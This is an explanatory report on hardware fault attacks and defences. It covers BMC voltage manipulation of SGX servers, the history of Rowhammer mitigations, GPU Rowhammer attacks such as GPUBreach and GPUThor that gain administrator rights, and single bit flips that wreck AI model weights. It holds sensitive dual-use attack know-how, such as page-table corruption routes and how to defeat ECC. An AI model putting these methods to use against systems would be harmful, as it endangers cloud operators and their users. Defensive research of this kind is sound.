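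A customer would have no warning of such an attack, because SGX's attestation covers neither the BMC's software nor the motherboard's wiring, and so cannot show whether the BMC can change the voltage. An attacker might alter the BMC's software before the server reaches its buyer. Chen and Oswald concluded that the lasting solution was to monitor or regulate the voltage inside the processor's package, and noted that Intel had recently presented such monitoring for critical parts of its systems.

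### Destroying a processor from software

The connection to the regulator also allowed attackers to raise the voltage. Murdock and colleagues had been unable to exceed 1.516 volts with the voltage register, and saw no faults at that level. Chen and Oswald used the BMC to turn off a protective circuit and reach 2.84 volts for about a millisecond, although the processor's specified maximum was 1.52 volts. Doing this twice permanently broke the processor. They got the same result with a second processor of the same type, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

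This attack does not depend on enclaves. An administrator can normally delete everything on a server but should not be able to damage it physically. Chen and Oswald suggested that criminals who had broken into a server might threaten to destroy its processor unless the owner paid a ransom. Customers who rent a whole physical server also have administrator rights on it, so they could damage the provider's hardware.

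The researchers believed that all Supermicro servers of the same generation, the eleventh, were vulnerable. They had remote access to two other models and crashed both by lowering the voltage, but could not try anything destructive. They did not know the commands for setting an exact voltage on an ASRock server motherboard, but they could switch off the processor's power. Restarting the server through the management network then caused an endless loop, and someone had to disconnect the power by hand.

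Supermicro confirmed the problem in 2022 and was looking into fixes for the eleventh generation. Its twelfth generation already checked the signatures on BMC updates and blocked commands to the regulator, and the attack failed on the model Chen and Oswald tested. Intel said its own server motherboards were not vulnerable, but did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX.

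## 2014 to 2026: Defences and what each assumed about the attacker

A manufacturer can stop many voltage attacks by disabling software control of voltage, which few people need. Rowhammer is harder to stop because every program opens DRAM rows to read memory. Defenders have tried to prevent rows from opening too often between refreshes, to keep valuable data away from rows an attacker can hammer, and to repair flipped bits afterwards. Some of these defences failed because attackers reached memory by a route the designers had not considered, and others because ordinary programs could read memory in a cleverer pattern.

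### Faster refresh

Computer makers first responded by doubling the refresh rate, so that memory recharged every row within 32 milliseconds instead of 64. A firmware update could make this change on machines already in use, but faster refresh helps only if an attacker cannot open a row enough times to flip a bit before the next recharge. The chips that Kim and colleagues tested still allowed more than 500,000 openings in 32 milliseconds, over ten times what one laptop in the 2015 tests needed. In 2016, researchers flipped bits with the refresh rate doubled and without using the flush instruction, which Google had banned from Native Client.

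Later chips need even less hammering. As few as 4,800 openings can be enough, and Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, give a range of 5,000 to 12,000 for DDR5. These figures count the openings of each of the two rows beside the target. Since a DDR5 bank can open a row every 46 nanoseconds, opening both rows 4,800 times takes

2 × 4,800 × 46 ns ≈ 0.44 ms.

To rule out bit flips by refresh alone, such memory would have to refresh every row about 72 times as often as the DDR5 standard requires. Kim and colleagues had already found that an eightfold increase imposed a large overhead.

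### ANVIL: Looking for hammering in the processor's counters

The researchers who defeated the doubled refresh rate also proposed a defence, ANVIL, which runs inside the operating system. Processors have counters for events such as cache misses, mainly to help programmers find out why software is slow. ANVIL watches for an unusually high number of misses, then samples the addresses involved. If the addresses are concentrated in a few rows, it reads the neighbouring rows, which recharges them. In the researchers' tests, ANVIL slowed programs by about 1% on average.

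ANVIL can detect hammering no matter how the program empties the cache, but it relies on the processor's performance counters. In 2018, Tatar and colleagues hammered memory through an RDMA network card, whose reads the counters don't record. The same year, Gruss and other researchers showed that a local program can avoid the counters too, by hammering from inside an SGX enclave. Intel hides enclave activity from the counters to protect the enclave's secrets.

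### CATT: Separating the operating system's memory

CATT, published in 2017, changes Linux's memory allocator to put the kernel's data in one part of physical memory and other programs' data in another, with unused rows in between. Seaborn and Dullien's page-table attack then fails because page tables belong to the kernel and are too far from any row that the attacker's program can read. ALIS later used the same idea for network buffers.

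CATT's designers assumed that a program could hammer only its own part of memory. But ordinary programs can also access some of the kernel's buffers, such as those for video. A program can also hammer rows it has no permission to read. When it uses an address whose location the processor has not recently stored, the processor consults the page tables. A program that chooses its addresses carefully can make the processor repeatedly open the rows containing those tables. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) lists this "implicit hammering" among the ways to defeat memory isolation. In Nethammer, the kernel itself hammers memory when it handles packets, so a barrier between the kernel and other programs may not help.

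CATT's designers also assumed that an attacker had to corrupt kernel data to take control. Gruss and the other researchers instead flipped bits in the code of sudo, a tool that lets approved users run commands as administrator. That code sits in memory that CATT does not protect.

### Target Row Refresh

Makers of DDR4 memory put TRR inside the chips. This avoids ANVIL's problem with network cards, because the chip receives every command to open a row, whichever device requested the data. TRR tracks rows that are opened frequently, and when the next refresh command arrives, the chip uses part of the refresh time to refresh their neighbours as well.

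However, a chip has little space for this record, so it can track only a few rows. Manufacturers kept their methods secret, which made it hard for others to judge how well the methods worked.

In 2020, the TRRespass attack got past TRR by hammering more rows at once than some chips could track. It flipped bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. The other 29 might have had better protection, or the researchers might not have found the right pattern for them.

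Blacksmith, first published in 2021, suggests that earlier attacks often failed because they opened all the hammered rows equally often. Its software searched for patterns that TRR missed by trying random ones, in which some rows were opened more often than others or at different moments between refreshes. It flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules the researchers tested.

Half-Double, which Google researchers announced in 2021, uses TRR's own refreshes to help flip bits. Suppose rows A, B and C are consecutive and the attacker wants to flip a bit in C. The attacker's program hammers A, and TRR protects B by refreshing it often. But refreshing a row also opens it, so TRR ends up hammering B, which is directly next to C. Together with the weaker disturbance from A, this can flip bits in C. TRR's designers had mainly considered flips in rows directly next to a hammered row. Memory isolation that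 leaves only one unused row between programs has the same weakness.

### Error-correcting memory

Most servers use ECC memory. The common scheme stores 8 check bits with each 64-bit word, chosen so that any two valid combinations differ in at least four of the 72 bits. A much smaller code with the same property stores a single bit four times, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. If the memory stores 0000, flips have the following effects:

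| Flipped bits | Memory now contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Repaired to 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Error detected, but both valid words are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | Wrongly "repaired" to 1111 |

The 64-bit scheme always corrects one flip and detects two. Three flips may bring the word within one bit of a different valid word, and the memory controller then changes a fourth bit, which produces that wrong word.

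ECC works well against cosmic rays and other random faults, which rarely flip three bits of the same word. An attacker using Rowhammer can look for a word with three weak cells, but the search is risky because two flips at once usually stop the machine. In 2019, ECCploit avoided this risk on DDR3 servers by timing reads. A read takes longer when the controller has to correct a bit, so the attacker can find weak cells one at a time without causing lasting errors, then flip three in the same word together. The 2025 attack ECC.fail got past ECC on DDR4 servers, and GPUThor later did so on graphics processors.

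ECC still makes an attack slower and easier to notice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the search causes errors that the machine can detect and Linux can log.

### DDR5 and Phoenix

For a time, DDR5 seemed much safer than DDR4. In 2024, an attack called ZenHammer flipped bits in only one of ten DDR5 devices, and SecurityWeek quoted its researchers as saying they needed more effective patterns.

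In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found such patterns by working out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips. Its blind spots are rarer than in DDR4 and spread over many refresh intervals, so an attacker has to keep the hammering in step with thousands of refresh commands, which normally arrive every 3.9 microseconds. A program that falls out of step hammers at the wrong moments, so Phoenix detects missed refreshes and adjusts its timing.

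Phoenix flipped bits in all 15 modules the researchers tested. On a desktop PC with default settings, it gained administrator rights in as little as 109 seconds. Many DDR5 chips also have built-in error correction, but the ETH Zürich researchers told The Hacker News that this did not stop Phoenix.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware notes that the researchers used only one AMD platform. The researchers told SecurityWeek that they limited the work to one manufacturer because analysing the chips took so much effort, and that nobody should consider other manufacturers' DDR5 protected. The results show that SK Hynix's defence is inadequate, but not how much DDR5 memory is vulnerable overall.

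Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%. Even at that rate, an attacker can open rows in a bank about 200,000 times between refreshes, far more than a bit flip requires. The faster rate therefore probably worked by giving TRR more chances to act, and a different access pattern might defeat it.

### Access failures and pattern failures

The attacks exposed different kinds of mistakes:

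| Defence | What defeated it | What the designers had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster refresh | Fast hammering | Pattern: a row can still open often enough |
| ANVIL | Network cards, enclaves | Access: the counters do not see all reads |
| CATT | Shared buffers, page-table reads | Access: a program can hammer the kernel's part of memory |
| CATT | Flips in sudo | Target: data outside the kernel can also give control |
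| TRR in DDR4 and DDR5 | TRRespass, Half-Double, Blacksmith, Phoenix | Pattern: the chip overlooks some hammering |
| ECC | ECCploit | Pattern: an attacker can combine three flips |

Designers can avoid ANVIL's mistake by monitoring row openings in the memory controller or the memory chips, since every read from DRAM passes through both. But TRR does this and still failed. A defence also has to work for every possible pattern of reads, including ones nobody has tried.

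### Per-row activation counting

In 2024, the standards body JEDEC added an optional defence called PRAC to the DDR5 standard. Each row gets extra memory cells that hold a counter, which the chip increases every time it opens the row. Unlike TRR, PRAC therefore cannot run out of space to track rows.

When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the controller may continue for up to 180 nanoseconds before it must send one, two or four special refresh commands. Each command blocks the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds while the chip refreshes the threatened rows.

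If PRAC's limit is low enough, no row can be opened often enough to flip a bit before its neighbours are refreshed. This guarantee holds for any access pattern and any source of reads, including a network card. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) calculated that PRAC could be secure even if 20 openings were enough to flip a bit.

PRAC's security depends heavily on how a manufacturer implements it, because several rows may need attention at once. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) reports successful attacks on designs that queue these rows and handle them in order of arrival. *QPRAC* (2025) gives priority to the rows with the highest counts. Herrmann and colleagues describe PRAC as still vulnerable, but this seems to apply more to particular implementations than to the counting itself.

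A more basic weakness is that PRAC counts how many times a row is opened, while Rowpress, a related effect, flips bits by keeping a row open for a long time. This can cut the number of openings needed by a factor of a hundred, and in extreme cases to one. Taneja and Qureshi leave Rowpress out of their threat model because the memory controller can prevent it by closing rows promptly.

PRAC also slows memory down when nobody is attacking, because the chip has to update a counter each time it closes a row. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4%, the same as for tripling the refresh rate. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports average slowdowns of up to 10% for two designs. Another design avoids most of the delay by keeping the counters in a separate part of the chip, but it can use over 10% more energy.

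The alerts pause the memory, so an attacker can trigger them deliberately to slow down everyone who shares it. Other programs can also detect the pauses, which may reveal something about how a victim uses its memory.

It is unclear how many modules on sale in 2026 include PRAC. Much of the research relies on simulations, and Herrmann and colleagues had to simulate the alerts because existing systems do not make them available to software. According to Taneja and Qureshi, large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so DDR5 without adequate protection may stay in service for more than a decade.

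### Microsoft's defence in the memory controller

Cloud companies that design their own processors can use the memory controller to protect such memory. One obstacle used to be that the controller had no information about which rows were neighbours. DDR5 addresses this with directed refresh management, in which the controller identifies the hammered row and the chip refreshes the rows around it (Makeenkova, Olgun and colleagues, *MORDOR*, 2026). This makes methods such as PARA, which refreshes neighbours at random, much easier to use.

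Microsoft has put a defence called Sigries into the Azure Cobalt 200, a chip for its cloud servers. Sigries divides each memory bank into sections and normally counts how often a small number of rows in each section are opened. This is enough for ordinary programs and does not slow them down. If too many rows in a section become active, Sigries switches that section to PARA for at least several minutes.

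Taneja and Qureshi found that this switch gives an attacker an opportunity. They assumed that a bit flips once both neighbouring rows have opened 3,000 times, and that PARA refreshes the neighbours after an opening with a probability of 1 in 150. The chance that the target gets no refresh during all 6,000 openings is

(149/150)^6000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

However, each row may already have opened 1,500 times when Sigries switches to PARA. Only 3,000 openings are then left in total, and the chance of no refresh rises to

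(149/150)^3000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 500 million times as much.

Microsoft's engineers knew about this weakness and limited it by making switches rare. Taneja and Qureshi say each section is exposed for at most one hour a year. But an attacker can move on to another section while the first is still using PARA. They estimate that a bit would then flip after about one second on average, compared with 13 years if the whole memory used PARA all the time. They also found that switching back from PARA to counting is unsafe, although Microsoft had described it as always safe.

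Microsoft has not published the settings it uses, so Taneja and Qureshi had to infer them. Their result is a serious objection to the design but does not show that anyone can flip bits in an Azure server within a second. They propose making PARA refresh more often around each switch. They could examine the design in this detail because Microsoft had described it publicly, whereas researchers had to work out how TRR behaved by experimenting on chips.

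Extra refreshes also take time from ordinary reads. Makeenkova and colleagues suggest that the controller delay such a refresh while it handles requests for other rows, and block only the hammered row. In simulations with six defences, programs ran 8.6% faster on average than when the refreshes always came first. These simulations assumed that between 125 and 1,000 row openings could flip a bit, far fewer than it takes on current DDR5 chips.

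### Estimating the remaining risk

PARA, PRAC and Sigries all require someone to choose how many times a row can safely be opened. Manufacturers do not publish this number, and Olgun and colleagues showed that measuring it once is unreliable. A row that was the most vulnerable of those tested in its bank in one measurement was less vulnerable than 212 others in another.

A 21% safety margin prevented every flip they observed in a thousand repeated measurements, but they could not rule out rarer ones. They therefore estimated how often errors would occur if the limit came from a single measurement and a simple ECC corrected one flip per 136 bits. Depending on the module, their model predicted an uncorrectable error every 14,200 to 102,000 hours, or about 1.6 to 12 years.

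The system also checked all memory for errors about every 65 hours and used a much lower limit for any row in which it had found a flip. With these two additions, the worst-case average time between errors rose to 18.4 million hours, about 2,100 years. These estimates come from DDR4 modules, so they may not apply to DDR5. A server operator with thousands of modules may still see errors even when each module is fairly safe.

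### AMD's firmware change

Owners of existing computers can do little except change how their memory refreshes. After ZenHammer, AMD recommended ECC memory, a faster refresh rate and processors that support refresh management, a DDR5 feature that gives chips extra time to protect rows at risk. It also advised against letting the memory controller postpone refreshes. However, Marazzi and colleagues found that the DDR5 systems they studied were resistant because of better TRR and did not use any refresh management commands.

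AMD released firmware updates against Phoenix for desktop and laptop computers in September 2025. By October 2026, new firmware for many Ryzen computers enabled Mixed Refresh Mode by default. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), reports that AMD confirmed in security bulletin SB-7048 that the mode defends against Rowhammer. The mode adds other types of refresh, each with its own timing, though the details depend on the motherboard maker. The change seems to have begun before the autumn. Wccftech lists the new default for AMD firmware from version 1.2.8.0 onwards, and the latest ASUS update used version 1.3.0.0.

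Antipov found no measurements of how much the mode slows a computer, and warns that the 8.4% figure for tripled refresh does not apply to it. People who had tuned their memory for speed may see crashes. They can return to the old mode, but they then lose the added protection. Since there are no confirmed attacks outside laboratories, some owners may well prefer the faster setting.

### Reporting Rowhammer to another machine

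HammerWatch, by Herrmann and colleagues, extends attestation, which normally covers only a machine's software and security settings, so that another computer can also check for signs of Rowhammer. It does not try to prevent flips.

HammerWatch records memory errors found by ECC and alerts from PRAC. An attacker who takes over the machine could delete an ordinary log, so HammerWatch also uses the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. For each new entry m, the TPM updates a stored value:

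new value = H(old value, m).

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. An attacker who takes over the machine can stop further entries but cannot undo earlier ones, which should already include the hammering needed for the takeover. To prevent the attacker from building a clean log from scratch, the other computer supplies a secret starting value after each restart, and HammerWatch deletes this value once the TPM has used it.

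When the other computer requests a report, it includes a new random number so that the attacker cannot send an old report. It then recalculates the hashes and trusts the machine only if the log lists fewer than three memory errors and fewer than three PRAC alerts.

HammerWatch correctly classified all 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious patterns in a test. However, the researchers generated the patterns and simulated the alerts and memory errors, so the test is weak evidence about error rates on real servers. Ordinary hardware faults could make a healthy machine look compromised, and an attacker who already knew where the weak cells were might need too few flips to reach the limit. HammerWatch also assumes that the attacker has no physical access and cannot tamper with the TPM. Until memory controllers make PRAC alerts available to software, it can only use the errors that ECC detects.

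## 2025 to 2026: Rowhammer on the graphics processors that run AI models

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). GLitch had already used a phone's GPU to hammer the memory it shares with the rest of the phone, but GPUs in workstations and data centres have their own memory. Many Nvidia cards use GDDR6, a type of DRAM built for graphics, while the most powerful data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in GDDR6, using an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

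### Why graphics memory was harder to hammer

To hammer a row, a program needs to know which addresses lie in the same bank. Nvidia hides the physical addresses of GPU memory even from administrators, so nobody had worked out the formulas that map them to banks, as researchers had for ordinary processors. Lin and colleagues noticed that a large block of memory usually ends up in the same physical place each time a program requests it. They timed pairs of reads within such a block, because a pair takes longer if the two addresses lie in different rows of one bank. With enough measurements, they could identify every row in a bank without knowing any physical addresses.

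GPU memory is also slow to respond. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with around 60 on an ordinary processor. At the same time, the attacker has less time, because the A6000 refreshes its memory about every 22 milliseconds. A bank can open a row every 45 nanoseconds or so, which allows at most

22 ms / 45 ns ≈ 490,000

openings between refreshes, shared among all the rows the program hammers. A single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, achieved only about a fifth of this. The researchers came close to the limit by having many threads read at once. They also added short delays to keep the reads in step with the refresh commands, as SMASH had done in the browser.

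Emptying the GPU's main cache was the easy part, because ordinary programs can use an instruction called "discard" to remove data from it. Nvidia has offered this instruction, which works much like CLFLUSH on Intel processors, since its Ampere generation.

GPUs also merge some repeated reads of the same row into one. This limited how often the early attacks could hammer a row, and researchers didn't find a way around it until 2026.

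### GPUHammer: One flip in a model's weights

GPUHammer flipped eight bits in the four banks the researchers tested, with at least one in each. Four banks of this card hold half a gigabyte, so later papers report the result as 16 flips per gigabyte.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, with five bits storing the exponent, or power of two. Flipping the highest exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In each of five well-known models, one such flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. On their project website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report a worst-case fall from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories in the standard test.

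The attacker needs to run an ordinary program written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its GPUs. To damage someone else's model, the program must share a GPU with that model, for instance in a cloud service where customers take turns on one GPU. The attacker must also get the victim's data into a weak cell, as in *Flip Feng Shui*.

The experiment also required error correction (ECC) to be off. In a July 2025 security notice, Nvidia said that the risk depended on the memory chips, the platform and its settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Its main advice was to switch on ECC, which would have corrected every flip that GPUHammer caused. But ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow AI models by up to 10%. Researchers later found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6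 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards whose memory chips have their own error correction turn it on automatically.

### From the GPU's page tables to the whole computer

GPUs also have page tables, which they keep in their own memory. By early April 2026, three groups had shown how to take control of a computer by flipping bits in these tables. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of two of these groups, GDDRHammer changes an entry in the lowest level of the page tables, and GeForge changes one in the level above. GDDRHammer also hammered from both sides of the target row, which produced about 64 times as many flips as before. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a count of 1,171 flips for GeForge on an RTX 3060, a card for home computers.

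An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also reach the rest of the computer, because each entry records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or in main memory. The attacker can make an entry point to main memory, then use the GPU to read or change the operating system's data.

The IOMMU, which Tatar and colleagues had assumed would restrict the network card in Throwhammer, can block this by limiting the GPU to certain parts of main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the computer only if the IOMMU is off, which Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPUThor* as a common default on Ubuntu.

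The third attack works with the IOMMU on. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, first had to get a page table next to rows they could hammer. Nvidia's driver groups page tables in blocks of 2 megabytes and puts the first block far from any program's data. Once that block is full, the driver takes the next one from the memory that programs use. A normal 2-megabyte page of data needs only a 16-byte entry, so filling a block with such entries would require

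(2 MB / 16 bytes) × 2 MB = 256 GB

of data, over five times the A6000's memory. The researchers found that if a program requests slightly more than 2 megabytes, the driver creates a separate, nearly empty page table for the small remainder. By repeating such requests, a program can fill the block with about 1 gigabyte of data.

The program must also predict when the driver will create a new block. It keeps the GPU's memory almost full, so each new block pushes other data out to main memory and causes a measurable delay. Just before the next block is due, the program releases the memory with the weak cell, and the driver puts the block there.

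The program then hammers the neighbouring rows. If the altered entry points to one of the attacker's own pages, the program gets the driver to place another block of page tables in that page, and can then edit them. If the entry points elsewhere, the program rearranges its data and tries again. The process took 17 seconds on average. Finding a suitable cell took much longer. About 21 hours of preparation and hammering in six banks produced 34 flips, nine of them usable.

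With control of the GPU's memory, Lin and colleagues stole a secret key from another program in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for the matrix calculations in AI models. The change reduced the accuracy of five image models to about 0.1% without altering any weights, so checking the weights would not have revealed the attack.

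GPUBreach takes over the rest of the computer through memory that the IOMMU has to let the GPU access. Nvidia's driver uses this memory to exchange messages with the GPU and does not properly check what it receives. One message contains the number of 4-kilobyte pieces to copy into a buffer with room for 16. If the attacker changes the number to 17, the driver overwrites the data after the buffer, including an address that it will later write to. The attacker can use this to change four bytes anywhere in the kernel's memory, which is enough to become administrator. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already found certain kernel addresses by other known methods.

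The IOMMU worked as designed in this attack, and Nvidia could prevent the final step by making the driver check the number. That would protect the computer, but the attacker could still read and change other users' data on the card.

### GPUThor: Hammering one row harder

All three attacks in April 2026 still required ECC to be off, because they produced too few flips to defeat it. In *GPUThor*, a paper for the ACM CCS security conference made public in August, Lin and colleagues explained why there were so few. GPUHammer's usual pattern opened 24 rows equally often, but only one was next to the target. The other 23 were decoys to overwhelm TRR, which could track about 16 rows. The row next to the target therefore opened only about 17,000 times per refresh period. On the cards the team tested, bits began to flip at 12,300 to 15,800 openings, so GPUHammer was barely fast enough.

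Blacksmith had solved this problem in ordinary DDR4 memory by opening the useful rows more often than the decoys. On a GPU, merged reads interfered with this method. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that carry out the same instruction together. Lin and colleagues found that a round of reads took 484 nanoseconds when it covered nine different rows, but only 469 nanoseconds when threads in one warp read the same row repeatedly, which suggests that the memory controller had combined some of the reads.

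Reads from different warps stayed separate, but if they went to the same 128-byte piece of the row, clearing that piece from the cache for one warp delayed the others. The researchers avoided both problems by having different warps read different pieces of the row.

More reads of the useful row leave less time for decoys, so the researchers also had to find out when TRR acts. They took a pattern that flipped a known bit and stretched it over more and more refresh intervals, the gaps between refresh commands. The flip reappeared reliably when the pattern lasted 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 or 36 intervals. All these numbers divide 72, so TRR probably acts about once every 72 intervals. A pattern whose length divides 72 would then be at the same point each time TRR acts.

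The final pattern lasts six intervals. It opens the rows next to the target 40 times during the first five, mixed with decoys, and uses the sixth for decoys alone. This adds up to about 110,000 useful openings per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as before. The researchers hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's pattern | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor's flips per gigabyte |
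|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The abstract's figure of up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks is somewhat misleading, because it compares the new result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on the less vulnerable A6000. When the researchers compared the attacks on the same cards, the increase was between 143 and 2,602 times. That still makes an attack more practical. On the A6000, finding a usable flip and taking control of the GPU's memory took nearly 22 hours with the old pattern and about a minute with the new one.

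### Why more flips defeat ECC

Nvidia's ECC protects GDDR6 memory in chunks of 16 bytes. Like the ECC in most servers, it can correct one flip per chunk and detect two. If n flips are spread at random over c chunks, the expected number of pairs that share a chunk is roughly

n² / 2c.

Each A6000 bank has about 8.4 million chunks, and GPUThor flipped 14,311 bits per bank on average. The formula gives about 12 pairs per bank, close to the 13 the researchers found. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the chance that both would hit the same chunk was about one in 8 million. Nvidia's advice was therefore sound for the attack it responded to, but it depended on flips staying rare.

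Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 chunks with two bit flips. They also found two chunks with three flips, both on the A5000. The cloud provider did not let them turn on ECC on that card, so they tested ECC only on their own A6000.

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported in August that a day of hammering one bank with ECC on had caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, in which ECC miscorrects the data without reporting an error. The final paper covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, but still only one silent corruption.

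Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. With about one error per hour and 18 minutes per recovery, an attacker could keep a cloud server offline for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spare rows. After less than 18 hours of hammering caused a ninth error in one bank, the A6000 reported that it was eligible for replacement under warranty. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card for free.

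### Did GPUThor gain administrator rights with ECC on?

Accounts differ on whether GPUThor has been shown to allow arbitrary code execution. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* says the attack opened a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights, despite ECC. OffSeq's *GPUThor* (2026), which summarises a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, says arbitrary code execution is a theoretical possibility that nobody has demonstrated.

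The paper supports TechRadar. Lin and colleagues obtained administrator rights on the computer with ECC on, and did so in two ways.

The first uses the silent corruption. Three bits flip in a page-table entry, ECC treats these flips as a single-bit error and changes a fourth bit, and the GPU keeps running with the wrong entry. The attacker can then continue as in GPUBreach, even if the IOMMU is on.

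The second route uses an uncorrectable error. ECC detects the two flips, but the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, and until then they can use the corrupted entry. The attacker's program cannot request new memory then, so it must predict where the corrupted entry will point and put a second page table there in advance. Changing the program's rights then takes less than a millisecond, and the new rights remain after the GPU has stopped. This route requires the IOMMU to be off, because the GPUBreach method is hard to complete in so little time. The researchers again assumed that the attacker knew the necessary kernel address.

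An attacker must also find suitable cells without causing an error that makes the GPU replace the row. To do this, the researchers increased the hammering gradually and looked for each weak bit separately. Programs took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when ECC had corrected an error, so the researchers could detect single bit flips without special privileges. The search took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

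Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a US network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised the notice for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and says that ECC alone is not a complete defence. In the notice, Nvidia does not dispute that the researchers took over the computer, but says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route they used.

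Turning on the IOMMU limits the attack but does not prevent it. Of the 27 errors on the A6000 that were suitable for the attack, 26 were uncorrectable and gave administrator rights only with the IOMMU off. The other, a silent corruption, worked with the IOMMU on or off. An attacker needs only one such error, though the researchers found no others in four memory banks.

Nvidia also advises owners to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. This monitoring should reveal a careless attacker, since most flips will be single-bit errors that ECC corrects and counts. It is less reliable against a long attack, because the counter largely stops working after a few thousand corrections and the GPU does not replace a row in response to silent corruption.

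### What access the attacks require

Every attack on GDDR6 described here requires running an unprivileged program on the GPU, which is the third of the five access requirements. The program must run on the same card as another user's work to read or damage that user's data, but it can take over the computer from a GPU in that machine even if nobody else is using it, so single-user workstations are also at risk from untrusted software. Someone who only sends prompts to an AI model normally lacks this access, because the service's operator decides which programs run on the GPU.

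Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether GPUBreach works when Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card into separate parts, or when the card's confidential computing mode is on.

### Data-centre chips with HBM

The largest AI models mostly run on chips with HBM, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nobody has publicly shown bit flips on a GPU with this memory, but the evidence that these chips are safe from Rowhammer is limited.

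Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on 1 gigabyte of memory in the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2, and flipped no bits. CyberInsider (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the same patterns caused no flips on the devices tested with HBM2e, a slightly newer version. *GPU Memory Exploits* says only that the attacks do not currently work on the A100 and H100, probably because error correction inside the memory chips hides single flips. Similar error correction in DDR5 did not stop the Phoenix attack.

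Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips on a special circuit board began to flip after about 20,000 row openings, not many more than the GDDR6 cards needed. If the chips on GPUs are similar, their protection comes mainly from TRR and error correction rather than from the cells themselves, and a better hammering pattern might get past both. The A100 and newer server chips can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other users' work but does not prevent silent corruption.

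GPUThor also produced no flips on three data-centre cards that use GDDR6 instead of HBM: the A10, L4 and L40. The A10 result is surprising because the card has the same processor design as the A6000. Lin and colleagues suggest that cards without flips may have a different version of TRR or may not be vulnerable at all. The A6000 results are a reason not to assume that these cards are invulnerable. In 2025, the best pattern then known produced eight flips in four of the A6000's banks, and a year later a different pattern produced more than 57,000.

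## 2019 to 2026: What software-induced bit flips do to AI models

A trained AI model is largely a file of weights. The company that runs the model can restrict write access to this file and check the file before loading it. These protections don't cover the copy of the weights held in DRAM while the model runs, which Rowhammer can change without write access.

Large models have billions of weights, and most single bit flips make no noticeable difference. Since 2019, researchers have looked for the flips that do.

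### How one bit turns 0.5 into 32,768

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit S gives the sign, five bits give the exponent E, and ten bits give a fraction F between 0 and 1. The value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F).

For a weight of 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and F is 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

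| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit (01110 becomes 01111) | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit (01110 becomes 11110) | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum. GPUHammer ruined five image models with flips of this kind. In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10³⁸.

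Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile, because flipping one bit changes the number by at most 128. Developers often convert weights to this format, a step called quantization, to save memory and energy.

### Reducing a model to guesswork

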